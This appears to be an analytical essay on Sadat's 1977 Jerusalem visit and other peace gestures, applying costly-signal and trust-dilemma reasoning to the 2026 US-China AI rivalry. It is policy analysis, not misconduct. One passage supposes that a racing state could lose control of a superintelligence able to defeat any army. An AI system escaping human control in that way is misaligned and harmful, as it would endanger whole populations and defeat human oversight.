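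Israel withdrew from Sinai in stages. It left the western two thirds by January 1980, and the two countries exchanged ambassadors a month later. Israel kept the remaining third, including the airfields and the northern settlements, for two more years, which gave it time to see whether Egypt honoured the treaty. Israeli soldiers had to drag some of the last settlers from their homes before the final withdrawal on 25 April 1982. Only the beach resort of Taba remained in dispute, and Israel returned it in 1989 after arbitration.

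A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows why such terms matter. Suppose that by leaving Sinai, Israel gains 1 if Egypt stays peaceful and loses 9 if Egypt attacks. If p is the probability that Egypt stays peaceful, leaving is worthwhile when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 9, so Israel must be more than 90 percent sure of peace. If the zones and monitors give enough warning to reduce the loss from 9 to 1, Israel need only be more than 50 percent sure. A hostile Egypt would also have less to gain from attacking, which makes an attack less likely.

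The visit gave Israelis reasons to think that Egypt wanted peace, and the treaty reduced how confident of this Israel needed to be. The visit still mattered to the treaty, because a government that thought Egypt was certain to attack would probably have rejected even these terms. But the confidence raised by the visit could fall again, as Israeli opinion did by January 1978, while the tanks stayed on the far side of the canal.

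Some trust was still necessary. Monitors can report a violation but not stop it, and after April 1982 Israel no longer held any land it could refuse to return. The United States partly made up for this by promising in a separate memorandum to support Israel if Egypt broke the treaty, as the US State Department records. The CIA judged that the treaty had significantly reduced the military threat to Israel by preparing the way for Egypt to leave the Arab coalition.

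### Carter without the visit, the visit without Carter

According to the U.S. State Department's historians, the Carter administration had been working toward a conference in Geneva, but after the visit it came to see a bilateral negotiation as the most realistic path. Sadat had therefore changed American policy as well as Israeli opinion.

The visit also strengthened Carter at home. Two months before it, he had said that putting major pressure on Israel would be political suicide, but in February 1978 he told Sadat that he could do so with Sadat's support among the American public. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting records Mondale adding that the Knesset speech had made Sadat one of the world's leading peacemakers in American eyes within 48 hours. Carter and Mondale had reason to flatter Sadat because they were trying to keep him in the talks. Still, Carter's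 view of what he could do had changed greatly, which suggests that Americans may have been the visit's most useful audience.

Without Sadat's visit, a partial agreement like those of 1974 and 1975 seems more likely than full peace by 1979. The secret channel through Morocco might have led to a deal on Sinai, but Carter would have had to abandon Geneva to support it, and Begin would have had to ask the Knesset to remove settlements for an Egyptian president who still refused to meet him in public.

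It is even harder to imagine the visit succeeding without Carter. Egypt and Israel tried to negotiate by themselves at Ismailia and failed to agree on a declaration of principles. The talks broke down in January and again in July, and each time the Americans revived them. Begin and Sadat could in principle have compromised over the settlements on their own, but they could not have paid for new airfields, guaranteed Israel's oil or replaced Egypt's Soviet weapons. Neither could have written a draft that the other would read without suspicion. Sadat's gesture got Israel and the United States to take a separate Egyptian peace seriously, and Carter then supplied most of what was needed to conclude it.

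### The peace since 1979

The treaty survived Egypt's expulsion from Arab institutions, Sadat's murder and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in June 1982, less than two months after Israel left Sinai. Mubarak recalled his ambassador over that war but kept the treaty.

The 2011 revolution was closer to the danger Begin had described. Mubarak fell in February, and in September a crowd broke into the building that housed the Israeli embassy in Cairo. The next year Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, which had opposed the peace from the start. Morsi also kept the peace, because he needed American aid and had no reason to want a war. Israel let Egypt send extra troops into Sinai to fight Islamist militants there. Morsi's presidency was a real but short test of the peace, since the army removed him in 2013 after a year in office.

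The war that began when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023 raised tensions along Egypt's border with Gaza. In May 2024 Israeli forces took control of the Gaza side, and an exchange of fire near the Rafah crossing killed an Egyptian soldier. Egypt protested and accused Israel of breaking its commitments, but neither government renounced the treaty.

Relations between Egypt and Israel were poor in late 2026. In early October the Israeli finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, asked in an interview what would prevent Egypt from attacking Israel, and answered that if it did, "there will be no Sinai". Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, replied on 14 October that Egypt had no territorial ambitions and that the treaty was still the framework for relations. Ben Ari (2026), in *'If they attack, there will be no Sinai'*, also quotes a statement in which Sisi's office wondered whether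 some Israelis had unjustified fears about Egyptian intentions, the psychological barrier that Sadat had tried to remove 49 years earlier.

Compliance with the treaty is also in dispute. The Israeli columnist Hagai Huberman wrote in August 2026 that Egypt had been breaching the limits on its forces in Sinai for a decade and that Israel was doing nothing to stop it. Israel agreed to some of the deployments, so an increase in Egyptian troops is not in itself a violation. Egypt's foreign minister, Abdelatty, has said that the Camp David accords still serve Egypt's interests but that Israel honours its commitments only "to a certain extent", according to *Maariv*. The Jewish Star's *Egypt is no longer your father's peacemaker* (2026), which is critical of Egypt, still calls the treaty vital to Israel and describes decades without war as no small feat, even without true normalisation.

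The framework for the West Bank and Gaza had no such success. Jordan and the Palestinians refused to join the talks, and Egypt and Israel could not agree on what self-rule meant. Israel wanted to keep control of security, state land, natural resources, the settlements, and even currency and postage stamps, according to JTA's *Cabinet Supports Israel's Autonomy Model for the West Bank and Gaza*. The one-year target date passed in 1980 without an agreement. Palestinians never elected the self-governing authority described in the framework, although the 1993 Oslo agreement borrowed the framework's idea of a five-year transition.

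The outcomes differed in large part because of how the negotiators wrote the two halves. The Sinai half had maps, dates and monitors, and either government could retaliate if the other broke its terms. The Palestinian half only set a goal, and once Egypt had signed its treaty, Sadat had little left to withhold if Israel failed to meet it. Egypt also gained a stake in the peace that the Palestinians never received. An Egyptian president who broke the treaty would risk losing American military aid and the land Sadat had gone to Jerusalem to recover.

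## Other dramatic gestures and how they ended

People study the Jerusalem visit because peace followed it. Leaders who make equally bold gestures and get nothing in return are less likely to appear in textbooks, so anyone who judges such gestures by the famous ones will think they work more often than they do. Suppose, for example, that 100 leaders make dramatic gestures towards an enemy and 10 of them get peace. If historians write about all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, a reader will count 10 successes in 20 attempts and put the success rate at 50%, when it is 10%.

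The usual advice is to start small. In one version, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make a series of limited concessions, continue even without a reply, and try bolder ones if the enemy responds in kind. Wheeler (2009), in *I had gone to Lahore with a message of goodwill*, describes the alternative as a leap of trust, a single conciliatory move large enough to change how the enemy sees the relationship. Wheeler thinks a leap can achieve more because suspicious officials easily dismiss small steps, but it also harms the leader more if the other side takes advantage.

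Wheeler's main example of a successful leap is Sadat's flight to Jerusalem. Sadat had made two earlier bold moves, and neither brought Egypt a settlement.

### The offer of February 1971

On 4 February 1971, a few months into his presidency, Sadat offered to reopen the Suez Canal, closed since the 1967 war, if Israel pulled its troops partway back across Sinai. Eleven days later Egypt went further in its reply to Gunnar Jarring, a Swedish diplomat acting for the United Nations. Jarring had asked both governments for matching commitments, with Israel to withdraw to the old border with Egypt, subject to demilitarised zones and guaranteed passage for its ships, and Egypt to sign a peace agreement. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Activities of His Special Representative* records that Egypt accepted, adding that Israel must also leave Gaza and settle the refugee problem.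 Israel welcomed Egypt's readiness for a peace agreement but said it would not withdraw to the pre-war lines.

Jarring's terms for Sinai were close to those of the treaty that Egypt and Israel signed eight years later. But in 1971 Egypt had only made a conditional promise, and it would lose nothing if Israel refused. Although it was offering peace, Egypt also still insisted on a mediator and would not correspond with Israel directly. When Israel responded to the Egyptian paper, Egypt's representative objected that this was improper, because Egypt had addressed the paper to Jarring.

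Distrust only partly explains Israel's refusal. On 6 February Prime Minister Golda Meir dismissed the canal offer because Egypt would not sign a peace agreement, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Egypt's offer called "meaningless"*. When Egypt said it would sign one, her government still would not accept the old border and wanted to keep at least Sharm el-Sheikh and a strip of land leading to it.

Sadat was also in a weak position at home. In March his National Security Council outvoted him when he wanted to renew the ceasefire with Israel. In May, Kassem writes, the war minister ordered the army to prepare to seize key points in Cairo, and Sadat survived because the chief of staff refused. An Israeli who believed the offer could still have doubted that Sadat would be in office long enough to honour it.

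A hostile Egypt should have disliked part of the canal plan. Egypt's one promising military option was to cross the canal and attack the Israeli troops just beyond it. According to Kassem, a wide no-man's-land in Sinai would have made the surprise attack of 1973 almost impossible, and Egypt would have had to close a working canal to fight. Sadat's national security adviser, Hafiz Ismail, later argued against an interim agreement partly for such reasons. But Sadat also wanted Egyptian troops on the eastern bank, which made the plan look less peaceful. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, did not think Egypt could drive Israel back, so a promise to give up an attack would have meant little to him.

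By February 1973, two years after the offer, Egypt was preparing for war. Writers still disagree about whether Israel missed a chance for peace. Indiana University Press lists Norman Finkelstein among those who think Egypt sincerely wanted an agreement, and Mordechai Gazit, who ran Meir's office, among those who do not. In January 1974, after the war, Sadat told Meir in a message published in the Israel State Archives' *The Separation of Forces Agreement with Egypt, January 1974*, "When I made my [political] initiative in 1971, I meant it". Israel still doubted him enough to want American aircraft to photograph his forces.

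### The expulsion of the Soviet advisers

In July 1972 Sadat ordered Soviet military advisers out of Egypt, and nearly 8,000 Soviet personnel went home. They had been helping to run the country's air defences, and Washington had wanted them gone for years. Sadat had earlier tried to get something in return. *The Russians Are Going* (Daigle, 2004) draws on a White House recording from May 1971 in which US secretary of state William Rogers relays Sadat's personal promise that Soviet ground troops would leave within six months of an interim agreement with Israel. Sadat still had no such agreement when he expelled the Soviet personnel.

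Washington gave Sadat nothing in return for expelling the Soviet advisers. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section in Egypt* instructed American diplomats in Cairo to show no curiosity about the quarrel. Kissinger assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would not play "little games" there. In his August *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon that he had agreed to a secret channel with Sadat but had refused any preconditions. When Ismail finally met Kissinger in February 1973, he complained that the Americans had not recognised the expulsion as a sign of goodwill, while Kissinger wanted to know what was new in Egypt's position on Israel.

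Kissinger at first thought Sadat had wasted a bargaining asset by expelling the Soviet advisers. He later decided that Sadat had been right, because a leader who bargained over the advisers might have had to keep them if the American offer was too low. Both judgements are reasonable, since carrying out the expulsion at once made it believable but also removed Washington's reason to offer anything in return.

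Sadat gave up less by expelling the Soviet advisers than it appeared. Egyptian officers resented the advisers, the public applauded their removal, and Libya and Saudi Arabia, which supported Egypt financially, had been urging a break with Moscow. The Soviet Union soon resumed arms deliveries and in March 1973 agreed to its largest Middle Eastern arms package up to that time.

Sadat's 1972 expulsion of Soviet advisers was also poor evidence of peaceful intent. Egypt could not carry out a large operation without the Soviets knowing, so if it planned to cross the canal, it had good reason to send the advisers away. Kassem thinks the expulsion cleared the way for war, while Daigle argues that Sadat wanted to move closer to the West and avoid another war. An observer in 1972 could not have told which was right. JTA's *Sadat's 'war-like' Speech for Home Consumption, Israelis Say* (1972) reported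 that Israeli officials concluded Egypt had no new policy. Sadat had also just declared in public that he would not turn to the United States. Egypt attacked Israel fifteen months after the expulsion.

Some historians doubt that Sadat really expelled the Soviet advisers in 1972. They probably go too far, since thousands of people did leave, but *Soviet Advisers in Egypt before, during, and after Their "Expulsion" (1972)* (2023) presents the memoir of a Soviet lieutenant who stayed on. The historians' doubt shows that even a physical act can be hard for outsiders to verify.

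### Nixon in China

Richard Nixon flew to Beijing on 21 February 1972. The United States and China had fought each other in Korea, and Washington still recognised the rival government on Taiwan as the government of all China. Like Sadat, Nixon visited the capital of a state his own country did not recognise, and television broadcast the visit around the world.

Nixon's visit to China was much better prepared than Sadat's to Jerusalem. Kissinger had been to Beijing secretly in July 1971 and openly in October, when he and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, drafted much of the statement to be issued at the end of Nixon's trip. They did not try to settle the future of Taiwan. In the final text each government set out its own views. The United States acknowledged the Chinese position that there was one China and Taiwan was part of it, and said that its eventual goal was to withdraw American forces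 from Taiwan.

Nixon lost some conservative support over his 1972 trip to China, and a Republican congressman ran against him that year partly because of it. The trip also shocked Taiwan and Japan. But Nixon's long record as an anti-communist protected him from the charge of weakness, and he won 49 states in November. The trip may have helped him politically more than it hurt him, so it does not fit the costly-signal explanation very well. Still, the United States would have had little reason to arrange the visit if it had meant to side with Moscow against China.

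Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, had his own reasons to believe Nixon. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and both Beijing and Washington wanted help against Moscow. Mao was also firmly in control, because Lin Biao, his defence minister and designated successor, had died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country. Within two years of Nixon's visit, China and the United States had opened liaison offices in each other's capitals, and trade had grown from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979.

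### The bus to Lahore

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 20 February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, took the first bus on a reopened route to the Pakistani city of Lahore. A passenger recalled in Business Standard that the bus stopped at the border and that a Pakistani army helicopter took Vajpayee and his host, Nawaz Sharif, the rest of the way.

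Vajpayee then became the first Indian prime minister to visit the Minar-e-Pakistan, the monument that marks where Muslim leaders called in 1940 for a separate state. Many Pakistanis believed that India had never accepted their country's existence, so the visit was close to what Sadat did in the Knesset. The two prime ministers signed a declaration, and their officials agreed that each country would warn the other of missile tests. Vajpayee gave up no territory and led a Hindu nationalist party, which made it harder to call him soft on Pakistan. His main risk was looking foolish if Pakistan betrayed him.

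Pakistan did so within three months. In early May, India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, and occupied high ground near the town of Kargil. The two countries fought for several weeks, and both made nuclear threats, before American pressure helped end the fighting. India's army chief at the time writes in *The Iron Fist* that nobody was more surprised than Vajpayee.

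Pakistani commanders had apparently begun preparing before the bus arrived. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, later claimed to have briefed Sharif on the operation twice before the summit and again in March. A Pakistani mediator, Niaz Naik, said Sharif knew nothing until late April. Sharif said in a 2006 interview that Musharraf had hidden much of it from him. Wheeler thinks Sharif probably approved some military action without knowing how far across the line the troops would go.

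A gesture is evidence about the person who makes it. Vajpayee's trip gave Pakistanis good reason to think that India was peaceful, but it gave Indians no evidence of what Pakistan would do. Indians seem to have concluded from Sharif's welcome that Pakistan was peaceful too, but Sharif could not speak for his generals. Wheeler reports that India even cut back surveillance flights near the Line of Control. If so, Vajpayee's gesture made Pakistan's attack easier.

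During the fighting, an official in India's foreign ministry partly blamed his own government for the failure. He said that Sharif had taken a risk and that India had given him no concession on Kashmir to show his army. But Musharraf did not want a compromise, and it is unclear what concession would have satisfied him. The Carnegie Endowment's *Are India-Pakistan Peace Talks Worth a Damn?* finds that India would accept the Line of Control as the permanent border, and that the Pakistani army's hostility makes any settlement acceptable to both countries very hard to reach. Naik, however, said that secret talks had been close to an agreement on Kashmir when the fighting began.

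Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999. A ceasefire was in force in Kashmir by February 2001, two years after the bus journey, but it collapsed that spring. Vajpayee invited Musharraf to a summit at Agra in July 2001, but they reached no agreement.

### Trump and Kim

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the American mainland, and President Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". On 12 June 2018 Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Kim promised to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

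Kim had already stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. He had also blown up tunnels at his nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists but no outside inspectors. Both steps were visible, but he could reverse them, and neither destroyed any of his weapons. The meeting itself benefited him because North Korea had wanted such recognition from an American president for decades, so he would have been just as eager to attend if he intended to keep his entire arsenal.

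The two men met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the most damaging United Nations sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more, and they left without an agreement. In June they met on the border between the two Koreas, where Trump became the first sitting American president to step into North Korea. Talks between their officials failed in October.

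Trump and Kim each had firm authority over their armed forces, and they exchanged unusually warm letters. But control and personal contact were not enough for them to do better than Begin and Sadat, who could hardly bear to be in the same room at Camp David. By June 2020 North Korea had resumed short-range missile tests, said it was no longer bound by its pause on longer-range ones, and blown up the office it shared with South Korea. Still, the danger of war was lower than in 2017, and Kim did not test another intercontinental missile until 2022.

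### Why some gestures led to agreements

| Gesture | Cost to the leader | What the other side could see | Control of the armed forces | Deal acceptable to both | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadat's offer, 1971 | Small, mostly anger at home | A speech and a conditional written promise | Sadat's was insecure until May 1971 | No, because of the border | No agreement; Egypt preparing for war |
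| Soviet advisers, 1972 | Lost military help, but offset by popularity and new arms | Soviet personnel leaving | Secure | None on offer | A war, then a disengagement agreement |
| Nixon in China, 1972 | Some conservative support; allies' trust | A president in Beijing and a joint statement | Secure on both sides | Yes, with Taiwan postponed | Liaison offices and trade |
| Lahore, 1999 | Risk of humiliation | A visit to Pakistan's national monument | Secure in India, not in Pakistan | Doubtful, because of Kashmir | A war, a coup and a fragile ceasefire |
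| Trump and Kim, 2018–19 | Small for Trump; a gain for Kim | Summits and reversible pauses in tests and exercises | Secure on both sides | No, on full disarmament | Talks stalled; some missile tests resumed |
| Jerusalem, 1977 | Large, with much of it still to come | Acceptance of Israel in the Knesset | Secure on both sides | Yes, on Sinai | A treaty; Israel leaving Sinai |

The size of the leader's sacrifice does not separate the successes from the failures. Nixon sacrificed little and got much of what he wanted, while the expulsion of the Soviet advisers looked like a large sacrifice and achieved almost nothing.

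Control of the armed forces seems to matter more. In *The Difficult Politics of Peace*, Clary (2022) studies 75 years of relations between India and Pakistan and argues that leaders need both a reason to reach out and enough authority to make the rest of the government follow. Lawfare's *India-Pakistan* finds much the same view in a book by Satinder Lambah, an Indian diplomat. The Lahore journey fits this argument well. But Kim had all the authority he needed, so control can only be part of the explanation.

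In both successes, there was also a deal that both governments could accept. China and the United States could postpone the question of Taiwan, and Egypt and Israel could trade Sinai for peace once the Americans helped to pay for it. Inferring that an acceptable deal existed because the two sides later made one risks circular reasoning, but documents written before the outcome help to avoid this. In February 1971 Israel refused in writing to return to the old border, whereas Begin was offering a substantial withdrawal from Sinai four months before Sadat's visit, and Kissinger and Zhou had a draft statement four months before Nixon's visit.

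Six cases, chosen for contrast, cannot prove that these conditions decide the outcome. Even if they were a random sample, two successes in six would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 78 percent for the true success rate. Counting Nixon's trip as a success is also a matter of judgement, since it took seven years to produce full diplomatic relations. The table leaves out leaders who considered a gesture but stayed home because they expected it to fail, and rivals who made peace without one.

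Comparing Sadat's attempts in 1971 and 1977 doesn't isolate the effect of his visit, even though the leader, the enemy and the land in dispute were the same. In 1971 he sent his promise of peace through a Swedish diplomat and failed, and in 1977 he went in person and succeeded. But in between, Egypt had shown in war that it could cross the canal, Sadat had overcome his rivals at home, and Israelis had elected a prime minister who cared less about Sinai. Any of these changes might have made the 1971 offer succeed if Sadat had sent it again through a diplomat.

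## The case that one gesture could ease the AI rivalry

Before 1977 Egypt's leaders refused to meet Israel's in public, but the presidents of the United States and China already meet often. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, while their governments competed over the most capable AI systems. Trump describes the rivalry as a contest with one winner, and told reporters that September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

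Later that month Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit. The White House announced a channel for handling serious AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each government would tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to China's account, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

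Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that AI should not be allowed to act by itself in major military operations. Bessent did not describe a way to check this. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

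Another visit would therefore be a much less costly signal than Sadat's, since Washington and Beijing already recognise each other. A meeting would also surprise no one, and Mitchell thought surprise helped an enemy notice a gesture. To imitate Sadat, an American or Chinese leader would have to offer something his country had so far refused to give.

Several authors have applied the theory of costly signals to AI, but none seems to have used Sadat's visit as an example.

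### Chip controls as a competing signal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI systems. The new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the controls and the agreement on military decisions. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI models, which he said attackers were using.

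Chinese officials may well see a conflict. The two governments face a security dilemma, since controls that Washington considers defensive are meant to keep China behind. In a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner point out that signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another.

A contradictory action could outweigh a reassuring one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a Chinese official thinks a United States willing to live with an equal is 1.5 times as likely to make the November agreement as one that seeks dominance, but only half as likely to tighten the chip controls. If both happen in the same week and the official treats them as separate evidence, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the official ends the week slightly more suspicious than before, even though Trump has just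 agreed to something reassuring.

An American offer of restraint had run into similar trouble in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, called for AI developers to improve their systems more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site 观察者网, he wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.

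Beijing rejected the essay within two days. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the essay fearmongering, while *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the reply to the commerce ministry.

A country that slows down only within its lead stays ahead, so the United States could do this just as easily whether or not it meant to dominate China. The proposal was therefore poor evidence of American intentions. Amodei, however, was mostly worried about the dangers of AI itself, and he does not speak for the US government. But foreign officials may not distinguish between private American AI developers and the government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind,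 a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power.

Relaxing the chip controls would be more convincing, because a United States seeking dominance would be far less willing to do it, and it could not take back chips it had already delivered. But the chips would speed up Chinese AI whatever China intended, which is the usual difficulty with reassurance in Yoder's account. China also might not value the concession much. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply.

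### Why both governments might prefer restraint

Egypt and Israel had a deal that both could accept. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China also have one, in which neither builds artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

Americans who want to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting lead that would let it impose its will on all rivals. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous. A rival that saw such a lead coming might attack the data centres while it still could. The winner might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their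 own government.

A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody raced, but it would still race if it expected its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with invented payoffs. The table shows how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
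| The state races | 2 | 1 |

Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text requires this order. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back when:

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

So the state needs to see only about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back. If both governments see the world this way, even a modest gesture might be enough to ease the rivalry.

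They may not see it this way. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not help, because a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this model to competition between companies. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he also thinks a lone winner would do better than two states that held back. A Chinese gesture could persuade him that China was peaceful, but he would have no reason to slow down unless he already believed that superintelligence was dangerous to the country that built it.

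The 11 percent also depends on what happens to a state that holds back alone. If its payoff were −50 instead of 0, because its rival could then destroy it, it would need to be about 86 percent sure that the rival would hold back too. James Fearon, who distinguished sunk costs from tied hands, gives a reason to expect a less severe outcome. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still be safe from invasion and could trust its rival on weaker evidence. His argument also casts doubt on the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume, and so on part of the danger that makes restraint attractive.

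Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples gives an idea of how strong a gesture would have to be. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad. The United States therefore builds it.

A Chinese gesture would reverse the decision if it lowered the Americans' estimate that China would build superintelligence from 20 percent to below 10. By Bayes' rule, a China that intended to hold back would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to make the gesture as a China that intended to build. That ratio is much lower than the ten to one in the invented example of Sadat's visit. But if the Americans had started out 60 percent sure that China would build, the ratio would have to be more than 13.5.

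Katzke and Futerman do not expect a public promise to be enough, because no realistic penalty for breaking it would matter to a state that feared for its survival. They rely instead on inspections and satellites, since a data centre large enough to train superintelligence would be hard to hide. Imperfect checks could work, because in a trust dilemma neither state wants to cheat unless it suspects the other of cheating. The checks' main purpose might be to create some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other comply. A dramatic gesture might provide that initial trust before the two governments agreed on a system of inspection.

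### Pledges and safeguards

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND proposes that the United States and China begin by formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects. He is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggested in 2025 that states could deter a race by threatening to sabotage any rival that tried to win it. Mazarr thinks such threats would keep both countries close to war, because neither could tell when the other's progress had become dangerous enough to justify an attack.

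His pledge resembles Sadat's "no more war". He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he sees such promises as a basis for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

Most of Mazarr's plan would protect the United States even if China broke its promise. He recommends dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity and investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Like the demilitarised zones in Sinai, these measures would reduce the need for trust.

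Mazarr is optimistic partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate the other. The governments would then have years to build confidence. Amodei's essay gives a reason to doubt this, since he thought AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer of 2026.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner offer examples of all four kinds of cost. A government could tie its hands by publicly promising to test AI models, or sink costs into testing facilities. It could incur instalment costs through continuing inspection and tracking the chips in data centres. Their examples of reducible costs include investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

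Many of these steps would appeal to a hostile government too. A state that planned to dominate its rival would also want AI that it had tested and could understand, so its spending on testing and understanding AI is weak evidence of its aims. Accounting for chips is more useful if the rival can inspect the accounts, because a government with a secret project would have something to hide.

Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They want to make a frightened rival less likely to start a war to stop American AI development. They think a rival will be hard to convince if it is certain that the United States both will gain such an advantage and wants to use it, but much easier to convince if it has realistic doubts.

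Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that, if it is, the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. They would put the danger at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent. An American gesture that reduced the 40 percent to 20 would halve the danger to 5 percent, which might be low enough that war would seem riskier. The reassurance might not have to last forever, since China could catch up or find another form of protection.

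Many of the measures Patell and Guest suggest for the near future are undramatic. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how they intend an AI system to behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Lawmakers would need to draft such a law carefully, since a failed 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, which might not include a sudden attack by machines.

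The Defense Department could also tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Patell and Guest warn that this might alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were on the way. They doubt that any single measure would be enough but think several together might be. A law would at least be harder than a speech for a later president to reverse.

### Four possible gestures

Neither government has announced anything as bold as Sadat's visit. The table compares four gestures that either could consider.

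| Gesture | Who pays | What the rival can see | Could a hostile state copy it cheaply? | How soon could the sender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renouncing AI dominance | The leader, in political support | A speech | Yes | At once |
| Halting a leading training run under inspection | The developer, in money; the country, in lost time | Idle chips at one site | Yes, if it has enough other sites | Probably within days |
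| Opening a major computing site to the rival's monitors | The developer and the government, in secrets | The chips and some of their uses | Partly, by moving secret work elsewhere | As soon as it expels the monitors |
| Keeping many of its chips in a third country | The country, mainly if it breaks its word | The chips held there | Not if it would lose enough of them | Only with the host's consent, or by force |

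Renouncing dominance would be the gesture closest to what Sadat did in the Knesset. In July 2025 Trump said America was "going to win" the AI race (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025), and the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). If Trump told an audience in Beijing that the United States would accept China as a lasting equal in AI, he would contradict his own policy and probably anger many of his supporters. By Bowen's standard, that political risk would make the speech more believable.

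Still, the speech would not slow American AI at all, and a United States that meant to dominate might give it to make China relax. Sadat gave Israel recognition, which Egypt could have traded for land. Trump would give up only a slogan unless he also changed a policy, most obviously the chip controls. Americans would find a similar speech by Xi even harder to judge, because they can see less of any opposition he faces at home.

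A state would sacrifice more by halting a training run, the process that produces a new AI model, than by making a statement. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The state could switch the chips off or disconnect them and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power. Inspectors could hardly confirm that the state had deleted a finished model, because its developers could keep a copy and run it on only a few chips. A halt would therefore be most useful before the run had produced anything dangerous.

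The size of the halt matters more than how dramatic it looks. If a country has ten equally large sites and shuts one for three months, it loses 2.5 percent of its computing for the year, which a hostile government could easily accept. If it shuts eight, it loses 20 percent, along with much of the income from AI services running on those chips. The lost computing time is a sunk cost either way. Patell and Guest consider sunk costs a poor way to show restraint because of the power shift problem, which is that restraint today is weak evidence of how a country will act after a large gain in power.

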